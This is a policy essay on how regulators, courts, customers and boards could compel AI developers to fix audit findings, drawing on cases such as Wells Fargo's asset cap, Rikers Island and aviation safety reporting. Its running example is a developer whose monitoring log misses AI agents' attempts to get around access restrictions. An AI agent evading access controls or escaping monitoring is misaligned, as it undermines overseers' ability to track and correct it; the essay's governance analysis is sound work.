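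Even a strong case depends on who runs the agency. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the White House task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines, so he could both oversee the promises and prosecute a company for breaking them. The FTC can also drop an order it has already won. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, as part of a review of orders that might burden AI innovation. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that the FTC rarely sets aside an order unless the company has asked.

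### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the important risks it faces. This duty now matters more for frontier AI, because Anthropic joined Google's parent company and Meta on the stock market in November 2026. An unfixed finding can make a company's disclosures misleading, particularly if the company describes a problem as only a possibility when an auditor has already found it.

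In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission charge that it had described misuse of users' data as hypothetical for more than two years after learning of an actual case. The developer with the incomplete log would run a similar risk if it warned that its monitoring "could" miss some incidents after an auditor had twice shown that it was missing them.

But the law does not require a company to disclose a finding unless it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A gap in a log would rarely affect the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud. An investor must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The standard is stricter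 for a new share offering, where the company can be liable for leaving a required fact out of the offering documents even if it did so innocently.

That standard may have influenced Anthropic to announce in its amended offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's criticism could have prompted the announcement, but so could the approaching share sale. Neither securities law nor investors made Anthropic adopt any particular safeguard. A listed developer can meet its disclosure duties by admitting that a fault remains.

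### Civil liability

People harmed by a product can sue the company for negligence. They must show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. An audit finding helps prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, since a company that received the report can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. If the company ignored the same finding twice, a jury might conclude that it was reckless, which in many states can lead to punitive damages.

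American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an auditor recommends a safeguard that would cost $2 million a year and prevent a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so refusing the safeguard would be negligent. If the chance were only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year and refusing would be reasonable. An audit report can show what the safeguard costs and that the company knew about it, but it can seldom show which probability is right. For a catastrophe that has never happened, experts on each side could defend very different numbers.

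Courts also look at what other companies do. The Cato Institute suggests that judges could come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, even for developers that never signed it, though this would have to develop case by case. But following industry practice would not always protect a company. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, an appeals court held the owners liable for not having working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs had none.

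To use a finding in a lawsuit, a plaintiff must first obtain it. In July 2026, Washington, D.C.'s highest court refused to block orders requiring Meta to hand over certain communications about its internal research on young users' well-being, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. Courts can therefore make a company disclose some internal warnings. But legal privilege might protect an audit that the company's lawyers commissioned to help them give legal advice.

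Liability is weakest against the harms that worry AI safety researchers most. People can sue only after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiff would have to prove that a particular unfixed fault caused the injury. If the fault were an incomplete log, the plaintiff would have to show that staff would have read the missing entries and acted on them in time. Liability for damage beyond a company's assets and insurance would not make it more careful, because it could not pay. The law may still change, since the White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

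### Contracts with customers and insurers

A contract can bind a developer before anything goes wrong, and the parties can set their own deadlines for fixing findings. The US government does this for cloud services. Under the long-standing rules of FedRAMP, the programme that approves such services for federal use, a supplier must fix a high-risk vulnerability within 30 days, a moderate one within 90 and a low one within 180, and must keep a list of those it has not fixed. An agency can suspend a supplier that falls behind, and a supplier that lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's loss.

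Private customers can do the same. Payment card companies require many online merchants to pass a security scan every three months, with no regulator involved. If the scan finds a serious weakness, the merchant has to fix it and scan again, and one that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. A bank that used an AI developer's agents could require the developer to close serious findings within 90 days and let an outside tester confirm the fixes.

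Insurers have an incentive to check too, because they pay when a known fault causes a loss. Companies that insured steam boilers in the nineteenth century sent their own inspectors and could refuse to cover a boiler until its owner repaired it. Insurers are less ready to do this for AI because they have few past losses to base prices on. In late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which would remove their incentive to check for AI faults.

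The main difficulty is that customers may have little bargaining power, because only a few companies sell the most capable models and a customer that depends on one may not be willing to cancel. Customers also care most about their own losses. A bank would insist that the developer fix a flaw that exposed the bank's accounts, but it has less reason to press the developer about flaws in its internal research agents, which the bank never uses.

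The government has more power as a buyer, but it may use that power for purposes other than enforcing audit findings. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* mentions an earlier order that restricted federal purchases of AI models the administration considered "woke". In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. A purchasing rule tied to audit findings would need published criteria so that a developer could tell whether fixing the fault would be enough to keep its contract.

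### Boards and trusts

A company's own board can act fastest, because it doesn't need to prove deception, find an injured plaintiff or wait for a contract to come up for renewal. It can tell staff to repair the log the same afternoon, or hold back a model until they have. But the board also answers for the company's commercial success, and a repair that delays a new model costs money.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have some legal reason to heed audit findings. Shareholders can sue directors who never set up a system for learning about the company's most important risks, or who knowingly ignore serious warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Inspectors had repeatedly found problems at its plants, but according to the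 complaint the board had no process for hearing about food safety. The accord's fourth layer would send audit reports straight to directors, making it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a problem. Such suits rarely succeed, though, and they protect shareholders' money more than the public.

There is little evidence that AI developers' safety bodies have used their strongest powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report, but did not. OpenAI's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had put safeguards in place, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. The committee may have acted in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it insists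 on corrections or approves everything.

A board's legal authority may also have little effect when employees and investors oppose it. In a dispute that was not about an audit finding, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace most directors. Meta's privacy committee was backed by a court-approved order, yet it had been in place for about three years when the FTC complained of the gaps that the assessor had found.

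### How the routes compare

The table lists the routes from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Route | Time to take effect | Who controls it | Does it compel a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | Hours to weeks | The company | Yes, if the directors choose to |
| Contract | 30 to 180 days, if the contract sets a deadline | Customers and insurers | Yes, while the developer wants the business |
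| Securities law | Days during a share sale, otherwise months | The company at first, then regulators and investors | No, only honest disclosure |
| Consumer-protection law | Years | The FTC and state attorneys general | Yes, but only after an order |
| Civil liability | Years, and only after harm | Injured people and the courts | Usually not, it makes the company pay |

The developer controls the fastest route, so that route is least useful against a developer that does not want to act. Contracts are the best substitute for an order because a customer can set a deadline in advance and stop paying if the developer misses it. The federal government is the most plausible customer to try this, since it buys on a large scale and already has a system for tracking unfixed faults in cloud services.

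Consumer-protection law would work better if developers made more precise promises. Suppose a developer publicly committed to fixing every serious finding within 90 days or announcing that it had not. If it missed a deadline and stayed silent, the FTC or a state could show that it broke its promise by comparing dates, without having to argue about whether its controls were "robust". Customers could write the same promise into their contracts. The six signatories could add such a deadline to the accord when they set their minimum standards in January, and a company that refused would at least have to explain why.

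## What should an order require, and what if it is ignored?

A deadline in a contract or a voluntary accord binds only a developer that agreed to it. A regulator with the power to give orders can set a deadline without the developer's consent, but courts will not enforce an order that is too vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" data-security programme. LabMD could not have known from the order what to do, so no judge could fairly have punished it for disobeying.

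### Turning a recommendation into an order

Suppose the auditor had recommended that the developer with the incomplete log "strengthen its monitoring of AI agents and give alerts appropriate attention". The developer could hire one more analyst, leave the alert software unchanged and report that it had complied. The table shows the recommendation rewritten as an order, with invented amounts and thresholds.

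| Part | Text of the order |
|---|---|
| Fault and evidence | The company's software closes an alert once a control blocks an attempt, so the attempt never enters the log. The auditor found 11 of 40 alerts missing for this reason last March, and the same setting on the new platform this March. |
| Result required | Every attempt by a company AI agent to get around an access restriction must enter the log within 24 hours, on every platform where agents run. |
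| Deadline | The company has 30 days. |
| Verification | A tester whom the regulator approves and the company pays will check 300 randomly chosen alerts and make 20 unannounced attempts. The company must give the tester access within two working days of a request. |
| Restriction meanwhile | The company may not give its internal agents more computing power than they used in the week before the order. |
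| Penalty for delay | The company owes $100,000 for each day after the deadline, and $300,000 a day from the 31st day. |
| Test for lifting | The regulator will lift the restriction within five working days of a test that finds nothing missing. The order ends if the company passes again six months later. |

The order lets the developer decide how to change its software, because the developer knows its own systems best. But the order covers every platform, since the fault came back when the developer moved its agents to a new one.

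The sample is larger than the auditor's original 40 because a small sample easily misses a rare fault. If one alert in 100 were missing from the log, the chance that 40 random alerts would all be there is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 percent. With 300 alerts, it falls to about 5 percent. But a strict test can be unfair. A log that missed only one alert in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time, so the company should be able to correct what the tester found and try again within days. The tester also makes its own attempts because a sample of alerts cannot reveal an attempt that never set off an alert.

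The right of access matters as much as the test. In 2026 a federal judge ordered sweeping changes at the Adelanto immigration detention centre in California and appointed two monitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Mold, larvae and dehydration* (2026) reports that three months later one monitor found the centre mostly out of compliance, while the other, assigned to review medical care, could not get into the building or see medical records. The detainees' lawyers alleged that workers had painted over mould instead of removing it. They asked the judge to hold the government in contempt and fine it $500 a day for each violation.

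Even a fine of $300,000 a day is only about half a percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so the restriction on computing power would probably do more to make such a company hurry.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve imposed a restriction of this kind on Wells Fargo in February 2018, after employees had opened large numbers of accounts and credit cards without customers' permission. It barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The cap was partly a response to old findings, since the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) records that supervisors had already found weaknesses in the bank's risk management that it had "yet to correct fully".

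Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit two plans, one to improve its board's oversight and one to improve its control of compliance and operational risks. Each plan needed a deadline for every component. After the Fed approved the plans, the bank had ten days to adopt them, and an outside reviewer acceptable to the Fed was to check the improvements by 30 September 2018. The cap would end once the bank had carried out the plans and completed this review to the Fed's satisfaction. A second outside review would then test whether the improvements worked and would last. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

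The order contained no fine, but the cap became very expensive for Wells Fargo. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in profit that year. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) cites one estimate that the total exceeded $36 billion after seven years. Any such figure depends on a guess about how fast the bank would otherwise have grown, but its rivals did grow. According to American Banker, the assets of Bank of America and Citigroup rose by 44 percent while the cap was in force, and JPMorgan Chase's rose by 76 percent. The cost of delay rose each year without any new decision by the Fed, because Wells Fargo fell further behind.

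Even so, the bank took more than seven years to get the cap lifted. The Federal Reserve removed it on 3 June 2025, after studying the outside reviewers' work and making its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). It kept the rest of the order in force until the bank had completed the second review, and ended the order on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The cap did get the bank's attention, and by 2025 Wells Fargo was spending $2 billion a year on risk and control. But the banking analyst Karen Petrou, interviewed by Campbell in *Wells shed its asset cap*, argued that if the bank kept failing to comply, supervisors should have increased the penalty to force it to act faster. The order allowed the Fed to add restrictions if progress was unsatisfactory, but it set no date for that decision. It also let the Fed extend any deadline at its sole discretion. The test for lifting the cap was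 whether the Fed was satisfied, so outsiders could not tell how close the bank was to passing.

### What could a regulator cap at an AI developer?

The closest equivalent to Wells Fargo's assets is the computing power that a developer gives its internal AI agents. A regulator could cap it at its level on the day of the order, so the company could keep working but not expand. This suits a fault in internal monitoring, since a developer that can't keep track of its current agents should not add more. But the regulator would first have to define agent computing and find a reliable way to measure it, whereas banks already report their assets every quarter on a standard form.

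A ban on releasing new models would be easier to check because releases are public. It would suit a finding about a weak safeguard on a chatbot that millions of people use. But it would do little about the incomplete log, because that fault is in the company's internal use of models, and the company could keep using an unreleased model internally. The ban would need exceptions for security fixes and for versions that are safer than the ones they replace.

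Stopping a developer from training its next model would put the most pressure on a company racing its competitors. It would be justified if outsiders could steal the model once it was trained, but disproportionate to a gap in a log. A "next model" is also hard to define, since developers often keep training existing models, and a company could describe a new model as an update. An order would have to cover any training run above a stated amount of computing, whatever the company called it.

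Any of these restrictions would hurt an AI developer much sooner than the asset cap hurt Wells Fargo. If rivals doubled their agents' computing power every year, a developer barred from increasing its own would fall as far behind in ten months as Wells Fargo fell behind JPMorgan in seven years. That speed makes a restriction more effective, but also makes a mistaken one more harmful. If the restricted company is more careful than its rivals, holding it back could increase the overall risk.

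A regulator can limit these dangers by starting with a mild restriction and writing the later steps into the order. For the incomplete log, the order could freeze the agents' computing power at its current level immediately, cut it by a quarter if the developer missed the 30-day deadline, and suspend agents on the affected platform after another 30 days. The developer would know in advance what each month of delay would lead to, and the regulator could take each step without reopening the case. The deadlines should pause while the tester is working, so that the developer is not penalized for someone else's delay.

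### Ten years of orders at Rikers Island

Binding orders can also fail for years, as they have in New York City's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. In October 2015 the city settled a class action over guards' violence against detainees. It accepted a court judgment with hundreds of provisions and a monitor, Steve Martin, to report to the court on compliance. The judge, Laura Taylor Swain, recounts what followed in *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (Swain, 2025).

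Martin and his team filed more than 50 public reports and made over 700 recommendations. He warned in 2018 that the pace of reform would become intolerable, and in 2019 he called it "glacial". The court issued four more remedial orders, all with the city's consent. The first, in August 2020, covered the use of force and staff supervision. The second, in September 2021, covered immediate security measures, and the third, that November, covered delays in disciplining guards. The fourth, in June 2022, set out an action plan for the most basic problems.

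Swain writes that the court had to issue several orders with substantially similar requirements because the jails had not complied with the earlier ones. For years, then, the court escalated mainly by adding instructions, and the city faced no set consequence for not following them. In December 2021 the monitoring team also warned that attempting hundreds of provisions without priorities would "simply immobilize the Department". For the same reason, an order about an AI developer's log should not also contain dozens of lesser criticisms.

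In November 2024, Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions of the judgment and later orders. The city had not disputed that the orders were clear or that the proof of non-compliance was convincing. By then, rates of violence and deaths in custody were higher than in 2015.

#### The decision to appoint a manager

Swain then had to find a remedy that would work. She rejected fines because taxpayers would pay them and because the city had shown no sign of responding to financial pressure, even after paying $37.2 million in one year over claims against its jails. She thought that jailing officials would do little to advance reform, and that releasing detainees would be inappropriate while other remedies remained.

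The city proposed giving its own jails commissioner extra powers and protecting her from dismissal by the mayor. Swain praised the commissioner but decided the job needed somebody independent of the city. In May 2025 Swain ruled that she would appoint a "remediation manager", who would answer only to the court. The manager could change policies, discipline and redeploy staff, hire senior officials and instruct the commissioner on matters covered by the contempt finding. In November 2025 the court rejected most of the city's attempts to narrow the role, according to the Legal Aid Society, which represents the detainees.

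Swain appointed Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons, on 27 January 2026, according to New England Public Media's *Former Vermont corrections commissioner appointed to oversee Rikers Island jail* (2026). That was more than ten years after the original judgment. In her 2025 decision, she had aimed for compliance within three years of the manager's start, but by March 2026 she was allowing up to seven, according to Infobae's *Un proceso judicial de hasta siete años buscará poner fin a la* (2026).

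#### The first year under the manager

In July Deml published the Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026), which counts 130 fires and 2,978 fights among detainees between January and May. The plan covers one year, and the city is to regain control of each area as the city meets the goals for that area and keeps meeting them. Some deadlines fell as early as September. Deml warned that if the jails missed them, "our intervention will deepen" (quoted in Kaye, *Remediation manager finds ‘chaotic’ conditions as Rikers reform effort begins*).

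On 1 September the chief of staff to Stanley Richards, the new commissioner, told senior officials not to share work or ideas with the monitor or the manager until they had briefed Richards. Martin learned of this from an anonymous tip. Deml rescinded the instruction, but Richards is the one person in the department whom Deml cannot fire (Kaye, *Rikers monitor rips DOC leadership over ‘grave concerns’ about transparency*). Swain warned the department that her orders gave the monitor "unencumbered, direct access" to every employee (Kost, 2026, *NYC jail reform seemed on track*).

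At the end of that month, the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) found that the constitutional violations persisted and might have worsened in some cases. The monitor again urged the department to focus on a few basics, such as knowing where its staff were.

In his next report, in November, Martin again called the pace of change "glacial". At least nine people had died in custody that year. He had also discovered a 2023 memo telling guards in one unit to strip-search detainees far more often than the department's policy allowed, and leaders told him they had not known about it. But *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026) also reports better cooperation under Richards and Deml. A consultant working for Deml had produced the first reliable count of staff posts in more than a decade.

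Deml had been in the job for less than a year, so it is too early to conclude that a manager with executive power cannot succeed. The ten years before his appointment are stronger evidence that orders and reports alone may achieve little, even when the defendant agrees to them.

#### How an AI developer differs from a city jail

An AI developer's shareholders would pay for a fine, so it should have more influence than a fine on a city. A regulator could also stop a company from expanding or releasing a product, whereas the city must hold people awaiting trial somewhere. And a developer's managers can usually change software and procedures faster than a jails commissioner can renegotiate union contracts or repair old buildings. These differences make an order more likely to work, although Wells Fargo had the same advantages and still took seven years to comply.

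An outside manager would be harder to use at an AI developer. Few people could run such a company, and most of them probably work for it or for a rival. The manager would also gain control over a very powerful technology, which could be a risk. American courts appoint receivers to run companies, but usually to protect creditors or defrauded investors. A regulator would normally do better to leave the company's managers in charge and restrict the dangerous activity until they fix the problems.

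### What must an order survive in court?

Wells Fargo consented to the 2018 order and gave up its rights to a notice of charges, a hearing and judicial review. A developer that refused to consent could insist on all three, so the regulator would have to prepare each order as if it would end up in court.

#### Notice and a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process, which normally means telling the company what it is accused of and hearing its answer first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. A freeze on training would cost a developer a great deal, so it would usually justify a hearing beforehand. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards. Banking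 law has such a procedure, which gives the bank ten days to ask a court to set aside a temporary order.

The auditor may have to testify at that hearing, so it should keep the forty alerts, record how it chose them and let the developer respond before the finding becomes final. An auditor that promised never to reveal its evidence would be little help to a regulator defending its order.

#### Appeal

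On appeal, a court generally asks whether the law gave the agency the power it used and whether the evidence supports its decision. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. A regulator that read a detailed rule about logs into a vague duty to "manage risk" could easily lose.

An auditor can help by tying each finding to a specific legal requirement and listing its other suggestions separately. Legislators should also decide whether an order stays in force during an appeal. Orders against banks stay in force unless the court suspends them, so a bank can't gain time merely by appealing.

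#### The right to a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court, because the charge resembled fraud claims that juries had traditionally decided and the fine was meant to punish. Courts have traditionally not needed a jury to order someone to correct a fault. A federal regulator could therefore probably order a developer to repair its log after an agency hearing, but might need a jury trial to fine it.

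It is unclear how often the regulator would need a jury trial to impose a fine. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed OSHA's workplace-safety fines to be imposed without juries, and the *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case without overruling it. A fine for breaking a new technical rule about logs might fall under the 1977 decision, while a fine for lying about the logs looks much more like the fraud at issue in *Jarkesy*.

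Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about similar fines on telephone companies that had failed to protect customers' location data. One court threw out AT&T's $57 million fine because the claim resembled negligence and the company had not had a jury trial. Another upheld Verizon's $46.9 million fine, reasoning that the company could have had a jury trial by refusing to pay and waiting for the government to sue. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review both cases.

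The federal right to a jury trial does not bind state courts, and the state AI laws already require attorneys general to sue for their fines. But when a jury does decide a case, the auditor has to explain the fault to people who have never seen an alert log. Jurors could judge a count of missing entries more easily than an opinion that the company's safety culture is weak.

#### Private auditors and public power

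In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest. Private bodies can still help regulate an industry if a government agency supervises them and makes the final decisions. The Court confirmed this in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy.

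The limit is most likely to matter when a private decision does irreversible damage. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped a private regulator of stockbrokers from expelling a firm before the government reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, so a review afterward might have come too late.

A law that automatically halted a developer's training whenever a private auditor recorded a second finding would invite the same challenge. A safer law would require the auditor to send a repeat finding to a public official, who would have to examine the evidence and decide by a fixed date. The official would also have to confirm the final test result before lifting the restriction. The Fed did much the same with Wells Fargo when it made its own assessment as well as reading the outside reviews.

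## Does the threat of enforcement make developers hide problems?

Auditors may find less if they have to report repeat findings to a public official. Outside evaluators mostly have access to a developer's unreleased models, internal logs and staff because the developer allows it. At present, the worst a developer can usually expect from a visit is an embarrassing report. If the report could lead to an order that froze its computing power, the developer would have a reason to invite fewer evaluators and show them less.

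The threat of enforcement could discourage a developer from looking for problems even before an auditor arrives. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) explains why a polluting company might avoid auditing itself. Some faults come to light only if the company looks for them, but finding one may make a regulator more likely to hear of it, for instance from a disgruntled employee. An AI developer that expected orders might likewise skip an internal test because it did not want the result on file. An engineer who would have volunteered a problem to a visiting researcher might answer only the exact question asked, with a lawyer in the room.

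Auditors have their own reasons to hold back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator who knew that one harsh paragraph could cost the client millions might soften it, or record a fault as a suggestion. The regulator would then know less about where to use its stronger powers.

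### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this other airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

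The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots' organisations mostly opposed it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), they distrusted the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or omitted data in an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA then asked NASA, which does not discipline pilots, to collect the reports instead. The new system opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month. By 2023 it was receiving 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA has used the reports to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts, and one early alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet.

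The protection has clear limits, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| A pilot reports an honest mistake to NASA | NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the report in an enforcement case |
| The FAA learns of the same mistake from another source | It can record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within 10 days |
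| The violation was deliberate, or showed that the pilot was unqualified | The pilot gets no waiver |
| The FAA has found the pilot in violation within the past five years | The pilot gets no waiver |
| The report describes a crime or an accident | NASA forwards it to the authorities with the names |

The FAA therefore continues enforcement alongside confidential reporting. It can still investigate any incident it learns about from another source, and a pilot with a recent violation loses the waiver. This exclusion shows that a regulator can be lenient about a first mistake and strict about the next without discouraging everyone from reporting.

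The waiver was broader in 1976, when one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident from discipline. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity" in 1979 because the agency thought it was hampering enforcement, but he compromised after pilots' groups protested. Today the waiver covers only people who file a report, yet NASA receives more than 20 times as many reports as it did at the start. More flights and online forms probably explain much of the growth, but the narrower waiver did not end reporting.

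In August 2001 Denmark made it illegal for aviation staff not to report a safety problem and illegal for officials to disclose a report. Prosecutors also could not use a report against the person who filed it. Reports from flight operations rose by more than 75 percent over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). Denmark made all these changes at once, so it is unclear whether the duty to report or the protection mattered more. But the fear of exposure does seem to discourage reporting. PSQH, a publication on patient safety, describes confidential systems in which reporting fell sharply or stopped after court proceedings threatened to reveal who had contributed.

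The objection is therefore partly right, since people speak more freely when the authorities cannot use their words to punish them. But while these systems protect a person who admits a mistake, the authorities can still inspect the airline and order it to repair its planes.

### Companies that report themselves

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) describes a separate programme for companies. An airline can escape a penalty by disclosing its own violation, but only before the FAA finds out. Southwest Airlines tried to use the programme after failing to follow safety directives on its Boeing 737s. It was too late, because whistleblowers at the FAA had already reported the problem, according to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*.

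The US Environmental Protection Agency also reduces penalties for companies that disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or had singled them out for closer scrutiny. If enforcement made companies more secretive, these plants should have been less likely to disclose. Regulators do not choose plants at random, so the link may partly reflect which plants they chose. Short and Toffel also found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but no evidence that laws keeping companies' internal audits secret did.

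A simple calculation suggests why scrutiny could have this effect. Suppose the fine for a violation is F, the chance that the regulator will discover it is p, and the reduced fine for a company that confesses is r. Ignoring other costs, the company saves money by confessing if:

r < p × F

If the fine is $3 million and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, staying silent costs a company $600,000 on average. The company would not confess in exchange for halving the fine to $1.5 million. If more inspections raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, silence would cost $1.8 million on average, and the company would accept the same offer.

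Confessing also means having to fix the fault. If the repair costs C, and a company that is caught must pay for both the fine and the repair, it gains by confessing only if:

r + C < p × (F + C)

If a repair costs $10 million and the problem has a 60 percent chance of being discovered, staying silent costs the company $7.8 million on average. Confessing would cost $10 million even if the regulator waived the whole fine, so the company would stay silent. This may help explain Pfaff and Sanchirico's conclusion that companies did not report their significant violations under the environmental agency's policy. Credit for self-reporting can lead companies to disclose many small faults but not those that are expensive to fix.

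### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors soften their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor every year. The state's regulator can fine or close a plant that exceeds pollution limits, and about 10 percent of the plants in the study had lost their water or electricity supply in the previous year. Auditors therefore knew that an honest report could seriously hurt the client paying them.

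Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. The researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than it cost to take the required measurements.
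- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' results.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

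The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

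Plants in both groups faced the same possible penalties, so enforcement alone cannot explain why the usual auditors lied so much more. They depended on the plants for work, and nobody checked their readings. Honest auditing didn't drive plants away either. In each group, roughly 70 percent of plants submitted an audit, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. (Some of the others had closed or disputed that they needed one.)

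The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Part of the package would also be hard to copy for AI. A second tester could check an AI developer's log much as an engineer can measure smoke again the following week. But two competent auditors might reasonably disagree about whether a risk report is convincing, so paying them to agree could make them cautious instead of accurate. Random assignment also works best with a large pool of auditors, and few organisations can currently test a frontier model.

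### How open are AI developers now?

Developers produce most of the published evidence about their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how it was tested. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The count covers only what developers chose to cite and what funders disclosed, so it may miss some outside work. Still, it supports the objection, because a developer could withhold most of this evidence by publishing less about its own tests.

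In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

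That second restriction would protect secrets, but it would also make an evaluator more dependent on one company and less able to notice a fault shared by several developers.

Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms can matter, since the company redacted nothing from some and most of the key evidence from another.

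The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows how evaluators adjust when developers choose whether to invite them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the outside team, from METR and Redwood Research, worked on seven questions agreed in advance. The team was originally going to visit for two days, and it received more complete transcripts only on its last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also told Reuters that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

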